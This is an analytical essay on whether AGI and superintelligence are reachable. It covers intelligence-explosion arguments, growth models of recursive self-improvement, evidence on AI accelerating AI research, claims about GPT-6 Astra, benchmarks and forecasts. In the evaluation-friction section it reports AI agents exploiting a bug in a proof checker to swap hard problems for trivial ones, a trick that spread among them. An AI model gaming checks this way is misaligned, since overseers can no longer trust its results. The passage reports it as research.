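The theorem is meant to refute the premise that engineers can soon do what evolution did. It combines two senses of "unattainable", since it offers a mathematical proof that the task would take too many resources. But it covers only learning from examples of behaviour, so it would not rule out emulation, which also uses information about the brain's structure. It would not rule out ASI, or even AGI defined by performance. A program that solved a problem in a way no human would think of would fail under the formula, because its behaviour isn't human-like.

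*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) raises a more general difficulty for the view that producing human-level language is intractable for every physical process. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people who can talk. Either the task was tractable, perhaps because the standard assumption about hard problems is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened. This doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem, because evolution had no examples of human behaviour to copy, but it does count against van Rooij and colleagues' broader conclusion that there is "no way to proceduralise or automate" the creation of minds.

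## Whether AGI would lead to superintelligence

AGI might not lead to superintelligence. Most people who expect it to are relying on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The median adult can't do that, so a machine that only matched the median adult couldn't either. Whether self-improvement would speed up or peter out depends on a few quantities that researchers have only begun to measure.

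### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's argument of 1965 starts well above AGI, with his ultraintelligent machine. Because it could design a still better one, he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers supplied the steps that lead up to Good's machine:

1. There will be AGI before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
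3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon after" means within decades, and each premise is conditional on there being no war, ban or other defeater. The arguments from the brain and from evolution support the first premise. Chalmers supports the second by pointing out that computer technology keeps improving. The third rests on Good's reasoning.

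That reasoning requires not only that each machine be better than the last, but also that the gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. If the gain stays at 10%, the fiftieth machine is over 100 times as intelligent as the designers.

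Chalmers therefore adds a "proportionality thesis", which implies that a designer who is 10% more intelligent is also 10% better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important, even though the difference in their ability was fairly small. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that intelligence is different from a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent and designed no computers. Both objections seem right. The thesis might still be true, but one example can't show that it holds over fifty generations.

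Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. If AI systems doing the research take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but machines might still become much faster than people before they reached the physical limit.

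### A model of the feedback loop

Economists can replace the proportionality thesis with something easier to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Software efficiency, $A$, is the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given level, so when $A$ doubles, half the computation is enough. If $R$ is research effort, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to

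$$R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to research effort. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. The exponent $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of $A$ divides the rate of progress from a given effort by $2^{\beta}$.

If AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them, so research effort might grow in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases with $\lambda = 1$, using an invented figure of six months for the first doubling.

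| | $\beta = 1.25$ | $\beta = 0.83$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.4 years | 2 months |
| Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | 12 years | 3 years |
| Time for all doublings | No limit | 4.5 years |

At $\beta = 0.83$, infinitely many doublings would take only nine times as long as the first. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so the exponents would have to change at some point, but we can't use the model to predict when. At $\beta = 1.25$, progress slows, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient within 12 years. Progress could therefore reach superintelligence even while slowing, if superintelligence is not too far away.

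Limited computing power could stop research effort from growing as fast as $A$. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a thousand researchers would be little better than ten if the laboratory had only enough chips for ten experiments. If research effort grows as $A^s$, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-s\lambda}$ times as long as the last. With $\beta = 0.83$ and $s = 0.5$, this factor is 1.26, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If a fixed stock of chips stops research effort from growing at all, the factor is 1.78.

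Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs 10%. An attempt to work out how far extra researchers can substitute for extra experiments was inconclusive. Laboratories can also buy more chips, and better AI may bring in the revenue or investment to pay for them. This adds a second feedback loop, but it works more slowly because chips and power stations take time to build.

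### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good evidence for what he calls the singularity hypothesis, that self-improving systems will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He discusses a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks extraordinary claims like this need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often stops. For example, a well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasts now have it levelling off at around 11 billion.

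He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, the United States approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

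The growth model already assumes that ideas get harder to find. This happens in both columns of the table, but in one of them progress still accelerates because research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's examples show that $\beta$ is above zero, but not that it is above $\lambda$. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective computing power kept growing at recent rates, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. They acknowledge that part of that growth comes from buying more hardware, and that artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

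Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Hardware is one bottleneck, since transistors are already close to the size of atoms and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. This makes endless acceleration implausible. But AI research ten times as fast would still be an enormous change, and it might be enough to produce an ASI.

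Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But the result depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of scale cancels out of their condition for acceleration, which depends only on how much more research a better model gets done.

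In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics such as Thorstad by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and has much better support. They also defend the strong version with their own growth model. In this model, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power, which amounts to setting $s$ at about 1.

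A commenter on the forum where the paper was announced objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two people, because copies share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked what would happen if a leading laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher on its staff. He argued that the copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas new hires would on average be worse than Ava. The commenter accepted this for the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would suffer from groupthink. Groupthink seems the more likely result, and it would put $s$ somewhat below 1.

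The commenters also corrected some of the paper's numbers. For one estimate of $\lambda/\beta$ from the history of software, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42. Progress would slow if the true value were at the bottom of that range and accelerate sharply if it were at the top.

### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to ASI, including recursive self-improvement. A laboratory could follow several at once, and progress on one would help with the others.

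The most predictable route from AGI to superintelligence is to scale up computing power, models and data, because performance has tended to improve with all three, roughly following power laws. More computing power is not enough by itself, since blind search fails even in chess and most breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that running millions or billions of very fast AGIs would amount to an ASI even if each stayed at human level. This is plausible if each copy is as good as an expert, but their definition of AGI requires only the ability of a median adult, and many median adults working together would not outperform 20,000 physicists at physics.

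A change of method might also lead to superintelligence, perhaps through new kinds of hardware or systems that learn by acting instead of from text, but nobody can forecast such a change.

Many AGIs could also organise themselves into companies or markets that are more capable than any single AGI. An AGI chief executive could speak to every employee directly, and so would need fewer layers of management. However, human organisations benefit greatly from having different kinds of people, and nobody knows how much near-identical models would gain by working together.

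Recursive self-improvement takes three forms. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors. They can also produce better training data, as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, with no change to its design. Finally, they can divide up work so that specialists have time to improve. As an example, Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food.

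They list seven frictions that might slow these routes or block them, and regard the importance of each as an open question.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models need good text faster than people write it | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
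| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks may never reach AGI | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems that learn human concepts may not form new ones | Learning from direct contact with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to test general ability above human level | AI that helps to write and check the tests |
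| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation hold developers back | Competition between companies and between states |

To illustrate the abstraction barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could derive general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. No person in 1600 could have done so either, so the thought experiment doesn't show that AI is worse than people at forming concepts. It does suggest that progress would depend on experiments, which take time however fast the AI is.

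The evaluation problem is more immediate, because a system can't improve itself reliably unless something can distinguish better versions from worse ones. In one study, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers but had no power to stop it. A self-improvement loop that relied on such a checker would produce systems that were better at exploiting it.

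### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI systems already help to build their successors, but people disagree about whether that counts as recursive self-improvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement means that AI systems can build their successors entirely by themselves. Two members of Cunningham's team, in a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, observe that others use the term for any feedback. They prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the number of people and chips stays the same. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, since ideas might get harder to find faster than the AI systems doing the research improved.

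Laboratories use AI far more than they used to. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But spending is an input to research, and more code does not necessarily mean better AI.

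The evidence about productivity is weaker. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high. People can misjudge such gains, and an experiment in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. According to Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

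METR tested AI agents on a problem where people had already made the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that each further 1% improvement had taken people roughly 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and reported that agents had so far made only small contributions.

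*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, after several prominent researchers remarked that AI was picking only low-hanging fruit. If the robot can't reach the higher branches, the harvest speeds up for a while and then slows again. AI research could speed up and slow in the same way, especially where little room for improvement remains. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

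### How close the loop is to acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available figures into a rough test. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single score. They put the return to research, $\lambda/\beta$, at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. A value of 1 is the boundary between the two columns of the table. They also estimate that multiplying software efficiency by $e$ (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the index. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

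They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, because $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. In the growth model, research effort then rises by only about 0.6% for each 1% gain in software efficiency. With no growth in staff or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

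This result could easily be wrong in either direction. If the real productivity gain was less than fourfold, the figure is below 9%. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and the benefit has probably grown. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than software efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

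The METR note calls the calibration very loose and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the other two, because such an AI might be too slow or have too few chips to cause much acceleration.

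Even a strong feedback loop might not lead to ASI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. The loop could therefore accelerate while systems made slow progress at running a company or treating patients, and those systems would not be superhuman across virtually all tasks. They would come closer to ASI if the narrow systems discovered something of general use, such as a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

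### What would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how much more research a laboratory gets done with a better model when its staff and chips stay the same. A laboratory could randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, and compare how far each team improved the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial. As a cheaper substitute for experiments on bottlenecks, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, computing power is the bottleneck and $s$ is well below 1.

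*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Benchmark scores can't replace measurements of this number, because it can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid while it is below 1 as companies keep buying more chips.

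Economists could separate the two causes only if laboratories published how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. Economists could then subtract the growth that comes from hiring and buying, and see whether the remaining doublings are taking more or less time. Outsiders have almost no data on what laboratories spend on agents.

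## How close current systems are to the goal

Some people think AI has already reached human level. Most of the recent argument is about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and which did very well on tests that earlier models had failed. Whether that makes it AGI depends on the definition, and people who say AGI has arrived seldom give one.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility. They also argued that language models perform statistical approximation and that this doesn't amount to general intelligence. The benchmark objection is stronger because anyone can check it by giving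 a model unfamiliar work, whereas calling a method "approximation" doesn't show what it can't do.

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, as Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports.

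Huang had made the same announcement in March, in an interview covered by Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). In August he called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Gary Marcus has pointed out Huang's financial incentive. A more basic problem is that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes.

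In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Agüera y Arcas argues that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Developers trained them only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so the models could also do things that nobody had trained them to do. One objection is that language is a distinct faculty in people, since someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

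This is a reasonable account of what "general" means, but it sets almost no minimum for performance. On Morris's scale, a barely articulate general system would be Emerging, whereas Genewein and colleagues require the Competent level. If AGI arrived several years ago, AGI alone does not bring the abundance its advocates promised.

The consultancy Forrester takes a middle position in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, placing Astra in the first of four stages that run from "competent" AGI to a possible superintelligence. Its analysts expect a competent AGI to work on related tasks for days and to notice gaps in its own knowledge, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system with those restrictions would not be general under most definitions researchers use.

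### Who can declare AGI

When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept (Huxiu, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识*, 2026).

Some of Microsoft's rights and income as a major investor in OpenAI once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term, so nothing in the agreement now depends on anyone declaring AGI.

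The change removes OpenAI's contractual reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft's reason to resist. It also removes the only arrangement that would have required outsiders to examine the claim and rule on it. Statements about AGI by Brockman and Huang do not trigger any procedure.

### Two scores for one model

The best evidence for Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a series of moves. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed it to test a definition close to Chollet's, under which an AGI can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. People can solve all the environments. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

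Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes as it plays and carries forward whichever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

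| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall, and they used about half as many tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. Presumably, with the Standard harness, Astra spends much of its effort reworking conclusions it had already reached.

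ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same interface, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next. Critics told Live Science that the adapter is proprietary and that rivals can't use it. That is a good objection to ranking models by the higher score, but it doesn't show that Astra failed to solve the games.

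About 500 members of the public had played the games earlier. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines by this measure. However, the action count begins with the game, so it excludes what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's original measure would take into account.

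ARC Prize says that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but the organisation is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, says that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, and he doubts that a single test of AGI will ever exist. The result is much more damaging to those who, like Landgrebe and Smith, predicted that machines could not cope with new problems.

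### Other proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research association, compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, it concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is an AGI. Nobody has published results for Astra itself on many of the tests, so the comparison separates direct evaluations from estimates and from earlier systems' results, and marks the abilities for which no comparable evidence exists.

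For Turing's imitation game, the society relies on earlier GPT models. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 more often than the person. Astra would probably do at least as well, but a five-minute conversation is a weak test of whether a system can do a month's work.

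The society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer can check.

OpenAI's own tests of office work come closest to Nilsson's employment test. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. The Charter's definition requires a comparison with people who do the work for a living, which none of these scores provides.

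Marcus and Brundage tried to settle the matter with a bet in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults could do four of the tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
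- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours

Another two tasks require the skill of an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The last four would be difficult for even the most able people: writing Pulitzer-standard books, writing Oscar-standard screenplays, making Nobel-standard discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify.

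Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, but ten completely separate systems would not count. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks only $2,000. As an ordinary wager, Brundage's side would make sense only for someone who thought the chance of winning was above 91%.

In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem reports that Marcus called Astra a genuine advance but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. A later unsigned news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, says he counted one or two. Neither count is official, because Marcus is a party to the bet and a panel of judges will decide the outcome. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it may be close to completing the mathematical task, but the terms require success on all 20 papers, which come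 from different fields.

Forrester complains that the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and he is partly right. A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the four hardest to pass, so almost every human would fail. Eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI, as both men agree, but a score of five or six would not be strong evidence against it. The four tasks for ordinary adults are more useful for judging whether a machine has reached the level of the median human.

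The latest published scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework predate Astra. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores of 27% for GPT-4, from 2023, and 57% for GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-5 was strong in mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge, but poor at storing long-term memories. Newer models almost certainly score higher.

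| Test | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tested directly: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | No ruling; Marcus's reported counts run from none to two out of ten |
| Hendrycks's ten domains | Latest score is GPT-5's 57% |

A missing result is not a failure. It does mean that the claim that Astra is an AGI goes further than the evidence.

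### How quickly the scores have risen

How fast results change matters more for judging a research programme than any single result, and scores on several tests have risen sharply. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, even without the adapter.

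However, these tests have clear right answers, and AI improves fastest on such tasks. Mathematics also makes up only a tenth of the total score in Hendrycks's framework.

METR tests models on software and research tasks that are closer to ordinary work, and rates each task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show how far the newest models exceed that length.

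The horizon also depends heavily on how often the model has to succeed. Huxiu reports a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments, so the 70-minute figure is the better guide to whether a model could replace a worker. Even 80% reliability would be too low for many jobs.

Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. The researcher had expected a gap of about four times. A model can keep correcting its work when a test shows what is wrong, but much of people's work has no such test. A 16-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean a model can do two days of work in every job.

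Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher says that the software engineering forecasts she made in January 2026 seemed much too conservative within about two months. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has AI reaching superintelligence during 2027, but the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the steps from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Steady progress on benchmarks would not be enough for this, because the scenario depends on AI systems taking over AI research.

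### Whether present methods are enough

Yann LeCun still thinks large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He and other sceptics point to problems that larger models have not solved.

One gap is continual learning, since a language model normally stops learning when its training ends. Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of the ARC games, but Huxiu observes that Astra discards such notation after use and can't build on it in later tasks. Forrester's analysts likewise concede that the learning they saw lasted only for a single session. Developers can save notes and feed them back to the model later, which helps, but people gain skills from long experience as well as facts they can look up.

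Data efficiency is harder to judge. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first took up the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. By that standard Astra does badly, even though it learns the rules of a new game in fewer moves than most people. But human brains are the product of a long evolutionary history, and it is unclear how much of a model's training should be compared with evolution and how much with a childhood. This question does not arise for definitions of AGI based on performance.

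Reliability matters most for long jobs, because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without error only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%. Huxiu reported that an AI running a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one case, but benchmark scores would not predict mistakes of this kind.

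Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has a different complaint. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Taken literally, the first criticism counts strongly in Astra's favour, because an AGI only has to match people, and Goertzel is an expert.

Many researchers shared these doubts in a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)'s 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question covered only current methods, so these respondents could still expect a new idea to yield AGI soon. They also answered well before Astra existed, and volunteers from one community may not represent the whole field.

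What counts as a current approach has also become less clear. Marcus has campaigned for years for symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. He feels vindicated because Astra builds and manipulates such models during some of its most impressive work. If he is right, the sceptics were correct that AI needed something more, but any who thought companies like OpenAI would not find it were wrong.

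### What forecasters expect

In 2020, the median prediction on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that the first general AI system would appear in 2062. By April 2026, the median had moved to 2032, O'Neill and colleagues report. The forecasting group Samotsvety puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%, and Elon Musk predicts AGI by the end of 2026, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. Hassabis's latest estimate is two to three years, which falls between Musk's date and the Metaculus median.

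Researchers have tended to give later dates, partly because they have been asked about harder goals. In a large 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, including physical ones, by 2047. In a smaller survey of AI researchers a year later, 63% expected AGI within 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could match the median adult at most cognitive tasks long before that, so these dates conflict less with the Metaculus forecast than they seem to.

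Financial markets offer another kind of forecast. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow more, so a widespread belief in imminent explosive growth should raise inflation-adjusted interest rates. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) applies this reasoning to Huang's announcement and finds that the market did not react. Investors may be slow to understand AI, or they may accept that AGI has arrived by some modest definition but doubt that it will transform the economy.

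## When a goal is unreasonable to pursue

AGI could be a sensible goal even if a system falls short of it. In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists can debate the aims of science, such as truth and simplicity, rationally instead of treating them as a matter of taste. He calls a goal "utopian", and unreasonable to pursue, if nobody can achieve it, if its supporters can't say what it is, or if nobody could tell when they had reached it. Goldfeder and colleagues' criteria for a guiding goal in AI are similar.

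### Laudan's three kinds of utopian goal

A goal is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out. A perpetual motion machine is a familiar example. *Epistemic Values in Science* (Iranzo, 1995) discusses Laudan's example of infallible knowledge. A scientific law covers an unlimited number of cases and people can check only some of them, so no amount of testing can make the law certain.

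A goal is semantically utopian if its supporters can "neither describe it in the abstract nor identify it in concrete examples". Laudan gives simplicity and elegance as examples, because most scientists who value these qualities can't say what the terms mean. This condition is fairly lenient, since someone who can't define a goal may still be able to point to clear examples of success.

A goal is epistemically utopian if people can define it but have no way to tell when they have reached it. Laudan's example is truth. A theory can fit every observation so far and still be false, so scientists who had found a true theory would not know it was true.

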